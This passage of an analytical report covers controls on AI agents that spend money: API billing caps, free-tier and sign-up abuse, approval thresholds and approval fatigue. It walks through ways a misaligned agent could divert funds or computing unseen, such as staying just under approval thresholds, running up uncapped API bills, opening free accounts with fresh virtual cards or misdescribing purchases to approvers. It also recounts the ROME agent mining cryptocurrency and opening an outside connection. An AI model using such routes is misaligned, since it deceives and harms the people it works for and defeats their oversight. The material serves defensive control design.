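Checking every invoice helps less when the spender writes the records. In ACFE's study, 39 percent of the frauds involved forged paper documents, and 28 percent involved forged electronic ones. Hassan wrote the invoices and reported the work as done, so a program comparing the two would have found that they matched. An agent could produce equally consistent records for every false purchase with almost no effort.

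The software needs at least one record that the buying agent can't write or change. For goods, this could be a delivery scan from the carrier, along with the employee's confirmation. For computing, it could be the supplier's usage logs. For repairs like Hassan's, the hospital could have checked the invoices against its visitor log. If the front desk kept the log properly, it would have had no entries for HT Mechanical's workers.

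## Cloud and API bills without a hard cap

In the bookkeeper example, the agent ran up $400 of usage on a cloud account that billed at the end of the month, and no card rule applied to that usage. Cloud providers often bill this way, and so do some companies that sell access to AI models through an API. They meter usage and charge for it later, so an agent can run up a large bill before the card's issuer receives any request to approve.

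### Use first, payment later

Google sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini API. According to Google's *Billing* documentation, costs on a postpaid account build up until the end of the month or until they reach a threshold that depends on the account's tier, and Google then charges the customer's payment method.

Suppose a company pays for such an account with a card limited to $1,000 a month, and its agent uses $5,000 of the service in January. The card limit doesn't restrict the agent's usage. It only causes the issuer to decline the charge when Google bills the card. The company still owes $5,000, because Google has already supplied the service.

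Some providers limit this debt themselves. A Together AI customer who has bought at least $5 of credit can spend up to $100 beyond its balance (*What is my negative balance limit?*, 2025). Together AI charges the customer's payment method for the shortfall at the start of each month. If that payment fails, the customer owes an invoice that buying more credit won't clear.

Canceling an account may not end the spending right away. According to OpenAI's *Canceling API pay as you go service*, a customer billed after use keeps access until the end of the calendar month. The customer pays for whatever its programs use until then.

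### An $82,314 bill in two days

A small software company in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini. In February 2026, its account ran up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, which cites the company's Reddit post. The company suspected that someone had stolen its API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's programs to the provider. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) places the theft between February 11 and 12. The company asked Google for relief but had received no adjustment by March 5.

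These figures come from the company itself, but other customers have described similar bills on Google's developer forum. One post, *Urgent*, reports a charge of $4,897 within 48 hours on a project with a baseline of $3. Another, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, describes a dispute that Google's support staff hadn't resolved after two months. That customer had created the key in 2018 for Google Maps. All these accounts come from people who want refunds, so the accounts are poor evidence of how common such bills are.

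A misaligned agent with a valid key would have the same access as a thief with that key. The Maps case also suggests that a company may underestimate U, the amount an agent can reach outside any card limit, if it counts only the services it meant the agent to use. The company should count every key the agent can read, including old ones issued for cheaper services.

### How far spending can pass a limit

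The Mexican company's bill grew by an average of about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, it would have passed the normal monthly total in just over six minutes, so the final bill depended almost entirely on how long the use continued.

Suppose a program uses r dollars of service an hour, and d hours pass between reaching a limit and losing access. W is the cost of work that the provider has already accepted and will finish. Then:

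*Overshoot = r × d + W*

W is small for short requests but could be large for an agent that works for hours on one task. Google warns that agent sessions and large batches of requests can exceed a cap. The table leaves W out and uses the average rate from the February incident.

| What ends the use | Delay | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API project cap | About 10 minutes | $286 |
| An alert sent at 11 p.m. and read at 8 a.m. | 9 hours | $15,434 |
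| A person who sees the rise on a Gemini cost graph | Up to 24 hours | $41,157 |

With a project cap of $250, the company would have owed about $536. Even an instant alert at $250 could have left it with a bill of over $15,000, because spending would have continued until somebody read the alert and acted on it.

### Limits that stop use

Google and OpenAI both added limits of this kind in 2026. The table shows where a customer can set one and how it pays.

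| Service | Where the customer can set a limit | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Each project | Prepaid by default for new users; Google is moving older accounts to prepayment |
| Other Google Cloud services | One service in one project, for a few services | Mostly postpaid |
| OpenAI API | The organization and each project | Prepaid for new accounts; some older ones pay monthly |
| Anthropic API | The organization and each workspace | Prepaid for most; monthly invoices for some |

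Anthropic rejects requests once usage reaches a limit set by the customer, which can't exceed the cap for the customer's tier, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Most customers buy credits in advance, except organizations with an invoicing arrangement, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*

OpenAI has changed its limits more than once. When it introduced projects in 2024, it said it would reject requests above a project's monthly cap. Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed this because he could put a demo online without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. Customers later found that exceeding a cap only triggered an alert. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports setting a $1 limit on a test project and still being able to use the project after receiving a warning email. The customer says OpenAI's support staff confirmed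 the change and said the documentation was wrong.

OpenAI introduced new hard limits on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI only sends alerts unless the customer turns on enforcement. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit. Given the earlier change, a company would do well to test its own limit with a dollar or so, as that customer did.

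Google's account-wide caps for the Gemini API, which started in April 2026, are much looser than its project caps. They range from $250 a month for new paying customers to $20,000–$100,000 or more for established ones. Google automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend. A company that pays $180 a month qualifies for the top tier after its sixth payment, when its total passes $1,000. Its account cap is then at least 111 times its normal monthly spending. At the rate of the February incident, spending would have taken nearly 12 hours to reach even the lowest cap in that tier.

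### What Google Cloud's caps leave out

Google extended spending caps to its wider cloud business in July 2026. Ordinary billing data can take hours to settle, but caps on AI services take effect within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). To act this quickly, Google estimates the cost from list prices, before any discounts.

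G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) describes a test by a Japanese reseller of Google Cloud in late July. The alert emails arrived and the service stopped at the limit, even though Google officially excludes accounts held through resellers. This confirms that the cap can work, but one test is little evidence of how long the delay would be under heavy use.

The caps cover only four services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building AI agents, and two services that run customers' code on demand. They don't limit the cost of virtual machines, which are rented computers that run until someone turns them off. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that computing and storage already in use keep running and costing money after a cap takes effect. At the earlier assumed price of three dollars per chip per hour, a machine with eight AI chips would cost $17,280 over 30 days.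 An agent with permission to rent such machines could therefore spend far more than the cap on its Gemini use.

A cap can also lapse. At the launch, Nambi described a block that lasted until someone lifted it, but Google Cloud describes one that ends automatically at the start of the next month, which gives an unnoticed agent a new allowance. If someone lifts the cap during the month, it won't take effect again until the next month unless they also raise the amount. Someone who lifts a $1,000 cap on the 10th to restore a service may leave that service uncapped for almost three weeks.

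The agent shouldn't have permission to change these settings. In the Gemini API, anyone with the editor role on a project can change its cap, so an agent that manages its own project might be able to raise the cap. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, a program with an organization's administrator key can delete the limit.

### Why computing matters most

AI agents run on computing power, and a misaligned agent might want more of it. On a metered account, it can get more without making a purchase or losing value in conversion, by using the key the company gave it for its work at a supplier the company has already approved. The agent doesn't need a card to do this, and the card issuer won't see a request for each use.

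Ramp's agent cards don't prevent uncapped cloud and API bills. In July 2026, Ramp still listed metered AI spending among the charges the cards couldn't pay. Its checkout guide, which describes the card as a way to make one authorized browser purchase, mentions no change. But a company can pay its AI provider with a different card, and the agent then needs only the API key to add to that bill.

The bill may not attract attention either. Ramp's *How to set spending controls for AI agents* reports that the biggest spenders on AI see their costs jump by 50 percent or more in roughly one month in four. If a company that normally pays $10,000 a month has seen such jumps before, an agent could use an extra $5,000 without making the bill look unusual, whereas the patient agent in the bookkeeper example gained only $300 from its card. Ramp sells software for tracking these costs, so it has an interest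 in making them sound unpredictable, but large swings are plausible because a change to one program can multiply its usage.

A less patient agent could use much more. With $82,314, it could rent 38 chips for a month at three dollars an hour each. The card would add only $300, so U would make up more than 99 percent of the agent's gain, and tightening the card limit would make almost no difference.

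### Why providers have avoided hard caps

A hard cap can shut down a service that a company's customers are using. OpenAI warns of this beside the instructions for its hard limit. When a prepaid balance at Google reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working at the same time.

Some customers would rather pay for everything they use than be cut off at a cap. One customer objects to the caps that Google introduced in April 2026 and asks why Google can't simply charge for whatever customers use (Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*). An online shop that earns $500 an hour through an AI assistant would lose $31,500 in sales if it reached its cap at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody lifted the cap until 9 a.m. on Monday. Such a shop might reasonably prefer to risk an unexpected bill.

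Metering also makes an exact cap difficult. The Gemini API charges for the length of both the prompt and the answer, so the final price isn't known when a request arrives. The provider also has to add up requests that may come from many programs at once. One participant in the OpenAI thread guesses that OpenAI stopped enforcing its earlier limits because of delays in counting usage.

These reasons apply much less to an agent's internal work. If an agent that compares suppliers stops on Friday evening, the company can usually wait until Monday. The problem arises when the agent and the live service share one limit, because the company then has to set it high enough for both.

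### Prepaid credit and separate projects

Prepayment can make a card limit cap usage as well. If the provider requires payment before supplying anything, a declined card stops the agent from getting more credit, so the company doesn't build up debt. Suppose an account holds $100 of credit and can get more only through automatic purchases on a card limited to $1,000 a month. The agent can then use at most $1,100 of credit that month, plus any overshoot.

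OpenAI turns on automatic purchases by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, and a monthly limit on them is optional. If the company in the example turns them off, its agent can use only the $100. But OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* also warns customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff. The account can go below zero before access stops, and OpenAI deducts the shortfall from the next purchase.

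Google also offers a monthly limit on automatic purchases, but manual purchases don't count toward it, so a company should keep billing access away from the agent. Google's prepaid credit covers only the Gemini API. Other Google Cloud services on the same billing account are still billed after use, so a small Gemini balance doesn't limit what an agent can spend on rented machines.

A company can give each agent its own budget by putting it in a separate project. Google doesn't set limits on individual keys, and usage from every key in a project counts toward the same cap. If ten agents share a project with a $1,000 cap, one of them could use the whole amount. If each agent has its own project with a $100 cap, one agent could use only $100 plus the overshoot. The agents should also have a different billing account from any live service, because Google pauses all projects on an account when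 the account reaches its cap.

A rate limit or quota, which restricts how fast an agent can use a service, reduces the overshoot. If an agent can use no more than $10 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs less than $2, and an alert that nobody reads for nine hours costs up to $90. The agent could still spend $7,200 over 30 days at that rate, so the company also needs a monthly cap.

A company can avoid most of the provider's delay by running its own gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests to the provider. Before passing on each request, the gateway would set aside the most the request could cost, or refuse it if the remaining budget were too small. Afterwards it would release any unused amount, much as a card issuer releases a hold. The agent would need a key that works only at the gateway, because it could use the provider's own key to bypass the check. The customer who tested OpenAI's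 $1 limit couldn't find a gateway that supported all of OpenAI's services. The company would have to block any services the gateway didn't support or rely on the provider's slower limits for them.

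## Free tiers, trial credits and computing that nobody bought

A spending limit applies only to what an agent pays for, and an agent can get some computing without paying. Many cloud providers offer a free tier, a small allowance that renews each month, or trial credit for new customers. An agent that signs up for one of these buys nothing, so the bookkeeper sees no charge. An agent may also have access to machines that its principal has already paid for. In the accounting above, both kinds of computing belong in U, the amount the agent can reach that no card limit covers.

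Much of the evidence about free accounts comes from cases in which people abused them to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run calculations for a currency's network and receive new coins in return, so they can turn computing into money without reselling goods.

### The PurpleUrchin accounts

In October 2022, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported a cryptocurrency mining operation that it named PurpleUrchin. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes automated sign-ups at services that build and run software for their customers. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. The accounts mined little-known currencies such as Tidecoin.

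In January 2023, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger count in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. Using more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data, the team identified more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku. It traced the activity back to August 2019, about three years before Sysdig exposed the operation.

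The operation peaked in November 2022, the month after Sysdig's report exposed it, when it was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It probably didn't sustain that rate for long, since Unit 42 found only about 30,000 accounts outside Heroku, which would take four to seven days to create at that rate. But Unit 42 warns that its GitHub count is incomplete.

The operators also used paid services that billed later, then abandoned the accounts. Unit 42 found unpaid bills, one of the largest for $190, and concluded that the operators had signed up with fake or possibly stolen cards.

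### What the computing was worth

In 2022 GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours, on a machine with two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. Sysdig estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month and cost the other providers $7 to $10. It based these figures on the prices charged to paying customers, so the providers' real costs were probably lower.

If each of the 130,000 accounts used one month's allowance worth $7 to $10, the operation took computing worth $0.9 million to $1.3 million. Over the 40 months from August 2019 to November 2022, that averages $23,000 to $33,000 a month. The estimate is rough because some accounts may have lasted a day and others several months. The busiest months must have been well above the average. Computer Weekly reports heavy activity in the second half of 2021 as well as the later peak.

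The operators would have earned very little. Sysdig estimated that they needed about $103,000 of GitHub's computing, at the price of its cheapest paid machines, to earn $137, so C, the share of value left after conversion, is about 0.0013. At that rate, three years of mining would have brought in $1,200 to $1,700. According to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*, the mining would have lost money if the operators had paid for the computing.

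Morin raises the possibility of larger motives. For example, someone who controls most of the computing behind a small currency can approve false transactions in it, which could be worth far more than the mined coins.

### Free accounts compared with a $1,000 card

The patient agent in the bookkeeper example had a card with a limit of $1,000 a month and could divert 30 percent, or $300. The table compares this with free accounts at Sysdig's 2022 values. The cash column shows what the agent would get if it mined on the free accounts and used the card to buy Walmart gift cards for resale.

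| Source | Computing per month | Cash per month |
|---|---|---|
| One free account at each of five services | Up to $55 | About 7 cents |
| 20 free GitHub accounts | $300 | About 40 cents |
| PurpleUrchin, on average | $23,000–$33,000 | $30–$43 |
| The $1,000 card, 30 percent diverted | $300 | About $260 |

An agent trying to get money would gain much more from the card than from free accounts. If it is trying to get computing, it keeps the full value of either, and 20 free accounts would provide as much as the card.

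Free computing is of limited use, however. A free machine with two cores and eight gigabytes of memory is far too small to run a large AI model, though it could run a small program that calls a model elsewhere. An agent would need 22 free GitHub accounts to keep one such machine running for a month. It could rent a similar machine with its card much more easily, so free accounts would mainly suit an agent whose card blocks sellers of computing, or one trying to keep charges off the card statement.

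Allowances have probably changed since 2022. According to Morin, abuse had already led many providers to rethink their free trials by then. A company can update the estimate by multiplying the current allowance by the number of accounts its agent could plausibly open.

### Checks at sign-up

Providers try to limit the number of accounts by requiring CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and a valid credit card. PurpleUrchin got past several of these checks. Unit 42 thinks its operators probably chose GitHub because creating accounts there had become easier, so a strict check at one provider may just send abusers to another.

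To deter abuse, a check only has to cost more to pass than the account is worth. At Sysdig's rates, a miner earns about two cents from a $15 allowance, so a check that cost three cents per account would make mining unprofitable. PurpleUrchin kept growing, which suggests that the checks cost its operators less than that or that they expected a larger reward.

The same check would do little against an agent that wanted the computing for itself. If each account cost the agent $5, it would still get $15 of computing, so a provider that had driven away miners might still attract such an agent. A smaller allowance works better against both miners and these agents. If GitHub cut its allowance to 200 minutes, an agent would need 216 accounts instead of 22 to keep one small machine running for a month.

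Identity checks should be harder for an agent to pass than for a human miner, because the agent would need its principal's details or a willing person, as it would on resale sites. If it used the principal's details to open many accounts, the provider could link them and might suspend the company's legitimate account too. The suspension would hurt the company but also alert it to the extra accounts.

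### Virtual cards at the sign-up page

A card requirement limits sign-ups only if new card numbers are hard to get. An agent with one card might get one free account at each provider, but an agent that can issue its own cards could use a new number for each sign-up. A provider that checked only for repeated numbers would treat each sign-up as a new customer.

A ceiling on the agent's total spending doesn't prevent this, because signing up costs nothing or involves only a small test authorization. Limiting the number of cards helps. Under Stripe's default of 25 new cards a week, an agent could open at most 25 accounts a week that each needed a separate card. If every account came with a $15 monthly allowance, after four weeks the agent would have $1,500 of free computing a month, more than the whole limit on the bookkeeper's card.

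This assumes that providers accept virtual cards, and there is little evidence either way. Neither Morin nor Unit 42 reports whether providers treated virtual cards differently or how many sign-ups the card requirement stopped. The accounts with unpaid bills suggest that some fake or stolen cards passed the sign-up check. A working virtual card would presumably pass too, unless the provider rejected virtual cards.

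A provider could sometimes do that, because the first digits of a card number identify its issuer. But rejecting every card from an issuer of virtual cards would also turn away companies that use them for ordinary purchases. Some agent cards might fail for other reasons. Ramp's, for example, can't serve as a card on file, so they probably wouldn't work for a free trial that requires one.

The company can find these accounts more simply by searching its card records for tiny authorizations from cloud providers, including any that were declined or never captured. Monthly statements normally leave these out. The search won't find accounts that required no card, so the company should also control which email addresses the agent can use and have someone other than the agent check them for sign-up messages.

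### The ROME report

PurpleUrchin's software did what people had designed it to do, but a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba has described an AI agent that used computing for mining without being told to. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mainly about how they built ROME, an agent for software work and other long tasks. ROME's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards.

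Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals in several training runs, so the team compared their times with its training records. The violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

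*Let It Flow* reports that the agent used graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. In another incident, it opened a connection to an outside computer, potentially bypassing some of the firewall's protection. Neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. The paper gives no figures for the processors, hours or coins involved, so readers can't work out from it how much value the agent diverted.

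The team then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). For the new training data, it wrote tasks with hidden security traps and paired them with examples of safe solutions. In one example, an agent editing code could take a shortcut by changing protected system files.

### Doubts about what happened

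*Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The phrase could mean that the agent sought money or computing as a means to some goal, or only that training produced unwanted behavior. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* takes the first reading and claims that the model decided money would help it finish its task. Several commenters object that the team never reported such a motive.

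One commenter also questions which model did the mining. The team describes the incidents in a section on preparing training data and says it used the resulting safety data in later training. The team had also recorded larger models attempting tasks so that ROME could learn from them. One of those larger models may therefore have done the mining before ROME's reinforcement learning began, although the team attributes the mining to the reinforcement learning stage.

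Another comment quotes a follow-up, which the commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to the follow-up, a model was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. The mining would then be a badly judged part of the task. This explanation is plausible but secondhand, and it doesn't obviously account for the connection to an outside computer.

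Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios.

The report is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent has sought money for its own ends. It is better evidence that an agent can use assigned computing for something nobody requested, though it is only one team's account. A card limit would have made no difference under any of these explanations, because the agent didn't buy anything.

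### Machines the company already pays for

An agent with access to its principal's AI chips could divert far more than one that relies on free accounts. An agent that used 5 percent of the time on an eight-chip machine would get 288 chip-hours in 30 days, worth $864 at the price assumed earlier. That is almost three times what the patient agent could divert from its card. If the company rents the machine at a fixed monthly price, the diversion wouldn't change its bill.

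Sign-up checks don't apply here, so the company has to limit the agent's access to the machines and monitor their use. Records of the agent's tool calls may not be enough. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing such records with a list of permitted actions. In the ROME case, this comparison could have flagged the outside connection if the agent had opened it through a tool that recorded the destination. It would have missed the mining unless the agent had also started that through a tool.

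A list of permitted destinations has much the same weakness as a merchant-category lock. In another case in the same paper, OpenAI agents had access to an online repository for downloading software and used it to exchange messages across separate tasks. The repository was on the permitted list, so checking destinations alone wouldn't have caught the messages.

The company can also compare the chips' total running time with the time its jobs should have taken. If a month's jobs should take 4,000 chip-hours and the chips were busy for 5,000, somebody should find out where the other 1,000 went. A gap of 288 hours would be harder to interpret, because ordinary jobs often run longer than expected. As with receipts, both figures should come from a source the agent can't change.

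## Human approval and the pressure to raise its threshold

A person who approves purchases in advance can ask what each one is for, which no card rule does, and can refuse before the agent spends any money. But reviewing takes time, and someone who approves dozens of requests in a row may stop reading them. Many companies therefore set an approval threshold, an amount below which an agent can buy without asking. As agents make more purchases, companies have a reason to raise the threshold.

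### What a Link customer approves

In April 2026, Stripe launched a version of Link, its consumer digital wallet, for AI agents. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the agent submits a spend request and gets a one-time-use card or payment token only after a person has reviewed the request. The approval threshold therefore started at zero.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* gives the example of a $35 book from Stripe Press. The agent sends the amount, the shop's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters. It can add a list of items and a breakdown of the total. The customer sees these details and has 30 minutes to decide whether to approve. If tax or shipping pushes the price above $35, the agent has to ask again.

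The agent writes nearly everything the customer relies on when approving a purchase. It could describe a purchase for its own use as something the customer had requested. At some shops that use Stripe's checkout, Link rather than the agent identifies the seller, which leaves less room for a false description. With an ordinary card form, the agent supplies the seller's name.

Link tells customers that they are approving only the amount, and that they are responsible even if the agent buys something other than what it showed them. Approval requires a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan, so an agent shouldn't be able to approve its own request. Approval is good evidence that a person agreed to the amount, but it proves little about what the agent bought.

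The wallet also has limits that apply even if the customer approves every request. In May 2026, Stripe's *Link CLI* listed a maximum of $500 per request. Stripe's later guide lists separate limits per purchase, per day and per 30 days, any of which can be unlimited. Link says a customer's limit resets daily and can't be increased.

### From single purchases to budgets

At the launch, Hill said Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported on October 19 that Link still listed such budgets as a future feature. By early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offered customers the option to approve each purchase or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest".

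It isn't clear how many customers can already do this. In late November, Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* still described the customer approving each purchase, and Link's help page still listed biometric approval as a requirement every time. Stripe may have only just introduced budgets, or may offer them only with some agents.

Approval has also become quicker. According to Stripe, people who use Muse, Meta's AI assistant, approve the total inside the chat. This is convenient, but customers then decide in the same chat where the agent argues for the purchase. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* reports that, in late October, selected US users could start depositing money for purchases by the AI shopping service Instinct. A deposit at least limits the total that the service can spend.

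According to Exame, Stripe claims that agents' purchases through Link increased 38-fold in a month. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Stripe hasn't published the underlying amounts. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that the number of agents on Link rose from about 70 in September to about 200 by mid-October, so new users, rather than more requests to each user, probably account for much of the growth.

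Consumers may want to keep approving their agents' purchases for now. Travel made up over 40 percent of agents' spending through Link in one recent week, and people have good reason to check a flight before they pay for it. Inc. Russia cites a survey in which more than half of shoppers preferred to make the final decision themselves. The pressure to raise the approval threshold is probably greater at a company whose agent places small orders all day.

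### A threshold in a business product

CoinsDo sells cryptocurrency payment software to exchanges and payment companies. In its *Programmable Wallet Authorization*, the customer sets an amount, and every payment above it goes through an approval process. Smaller payments go out automatically at any hour. CoinsDo recommends automation for frequent, low-value payments, and human review only where it "changes the risk profile".

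Compared with Link's original design, this saves the reviewer a lot of work but gives up any chance to stop a small payment. How much of each depends on the threshold and on the mix of purchases:

*Review time = purchases × share above the threshold × minutes per review*

Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a day totaling $2,000, its daily limit. Twenty-four of the purchases cost $10 each, 12 cost $50 and four cost $290. Each human review takes three minutes.

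| Threshold | Purchases reviewed | Review time per day | Spent without approval per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 hours | $0 |
| $25 | 16 (40%) | 48 minutes | $240 (12%) |
| $100 | 4 (10%) | 12 minutes | $840 (42%) |

Raising the threshold from $25 to $100 cuts the review time by three-quarters and lets through three and a half times as much money.

These figures describe an agent that doesn't consider the threshold when it chooses amounts. A misaligned agent could deliberately stay below it, as Petrone did with the $10,000 approval limit at Yale. It could spend almost the whole $2,000 without any review, in 20 purchases just under $100 or 80 just under $25. The agent would have to make more purchases under the lower threshold, which someone might notice, but in both cases only the daily limit caps unapproved spending.

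### Approvers at Veterans Affairs

VA tries to keep the workload manageable by limiting an approving official to 25 purchase card accounts, or 40 for prosthetics. In the year to June 2023, VA OIG found 26 officials outside prosthetics who were over the limit. They oversaw 787 accounts, with about 240,800 transactions worth $273.3 million.

VA OIG puts this at about 9 percent of transactions and 10 percent of spending. Those figures are correct only as shares of purchases outside prosthetics. As shares of all VA card purchases, they are about 4 and 5 percent.

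Each of the 26 officials had about 37 transactions per working day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly two hours a day, on top of the official's other work. The overloaded prosthetics officials had 93 a day, which would take more than four and a half hours.

VA OIG treats these workloads as a risk factor, but it didn't test whether the overloaded officials missed more bad purchases than their colleagues.

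VA's rule would also work badly for agents because it limits the number of accounts per official. An agent with one card would count as one of an official's 25 accounts whether it made five purchases a day or 500. A company would do better to limit the number of requests each reviewer receives.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, provides better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It originally asked the user by default before changing a file or running a command. These actions aren't purchases, but the reviewer is in a similar position, since the agent proposes something, usually harmless, and waits for a click.

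Users approved 93 percent of prompts according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to refuse when they get one large decision instead of many small ones.

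Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

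Testers might be more careful with their own code, and much more careful with their own money. Fatigue may also not be the only cause of the fall from 17 to 5 percent, since testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and be less careful from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published the results to support replacing manual prompts with an automated check. Still, testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so a reviewer who caught three times as many would miss most of them. Diverted purchases could be harder to recognize than these obviously dangerous commands, because a diverted purchase could look like any other.

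By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If people treat purchase requests the same way, an agent's approval threshold will tend to rise without anyone studying whether the agent's record justifies it.

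Automated review did much better than the human testers in the experiment. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed. A company could put a similar check on purchases below its threshold, though Anthropic's result doesn't show how well it would recognize a purchase that serves the wrong person. If the checking model shares the buying agent's fault, it may approve the purchases it should block.

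Even weak review can expose an agent that repeatedly diverts money. If a reviewer catches 13.6 percent of diverted purchases and each review is independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 77 percent. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, the chance is about 40 percent. In practice, the reviews aren't independent, because someone who has approved a supplier once will probably approve it again.

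### The federal micropurchase threshold

The US government's micropurchase threshold, below which employees can skip the usual contracting rules, has risen since 2006, when it was $2,500. By February 2017, according to GAO, it was $3,500 for most purchases. At VA it rose to $10,000 in June 2018 and to $20,000 in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, but by July 2022 it was back at $10,000.

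Inflation accounts for only a small part of this increase. US consumer prices rose by about 20 percent between 2006 and early 2017, which would have raised the $2,500 threshold to about $3,000. By 2023 prices were about half again as high as in 2006, which would have raised it to about $3,750. The $10,000 threshold was therefore about 2.7 times as high in real terms as the 2006 threshold. Most of that real increase came in 2018, when the threshold at VA nearly tripled although prices had risen by only about 3 percent since February 2017.

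Purchases below the threshold are still supposed to be reviewed. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance is for cardholders to keep a record of the request, and of prior approval if the purchase was their own idea. The Department of the Interior went further than other agencies by giving its cardholders blanket authority for most micropurchases, with no record of a request or approval.

In 2017, GAO recommended that Interior require those records. Interior replied that the effort would cost taxpayers more than it saved. GAO acknowledged that approval could be difficult for field staff and suggested advance approvals that were "broad, but not unlimited". Interior declined, and GAO closed the recommendation with the policy unchanged.

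GAO's summary gives no figures for Interior's claim, but a rough test is possible. The average federal micropurchase in fiscal year 2014 was about $510. If approving one takes three minutes at an assumed $60 an hour, it costs $3, or 0.6 percent of the average purchase. Prior approval would pay for itself if it prevented fraud and waste worth more than 0.6 percent of spending. Interior's position is plausible if most of its employees are honest and approvers usually don't look closely at what they approve.

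### Raising the threshold and capping the total

The same calculation supports a higher threshold for the agent that makes 40 purchases a day. Raising it from $25 to $100 saves 36 minutes of review a day, or 12 hours over 20 working days, worth $720 at $60 an hour. It also lets another $12,000 a month through without approval. Reviewing those purchases would be worthwhile only if the agent was diverting more than 6 percent of that money, assuming reviewers caught every diverted purchase, or more than 44 percent if they caught 13.6 percent.

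Reviewers can also spend the saved time on larger purchases. A reviewer who spends 48 minutes on 16 requests could instead spend 12 minutes on each of the four that cost $290, long enough to look up the seller and check with the employee who needs the goods. The 39 percent rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people may use the extra time well.

Small purchases still add up. A misaligned agent that stays below either threshold can spend about $40,000 unseen over 20 working days.

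A cap on total unapproved spending, like the weekly one suggested earlier against split purchases, addresses this problem. The agent in the example normally spends $840 a day in purchases below $100. Suppose the company keeps the $100 threshold but also requires approval for any purchase that would take the day's unapproved total above $1,000. A normal day still needs only four reviews, and a misaligned agent can spend at most $1,000 a day without approval. Compared with the $25 threshold, this halves the company's exposure and requires a quarter as many reviews.

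Some products already combine the two kinds of limit. The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* describes an agent for individuals and businesses, who set its spending limits, daily caps and permitted merchants. The agent can't change these rules, and any payment outside them is held until the user approves it. Card issuers have only seconds to answer, so a card purchase outside the rules presumably fails at first and the agent tries again after approval. In Lightspark's *Approvals and audit*, the payment system checks each request against both the agent's policy and a spending pool. It refuses requests that violate either one, and carries out the others immediately or holds them for approval.

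Budgets like the one Link advertises need similar conditions. *Spend permissions*, from the Stripe-backed payments blockchain Tempo, requires every standing approval to include a spending limit and a list of permitted actions, because an approval without them would be too broad for a user to review safely. This is close to what GAO proposed to Interior.

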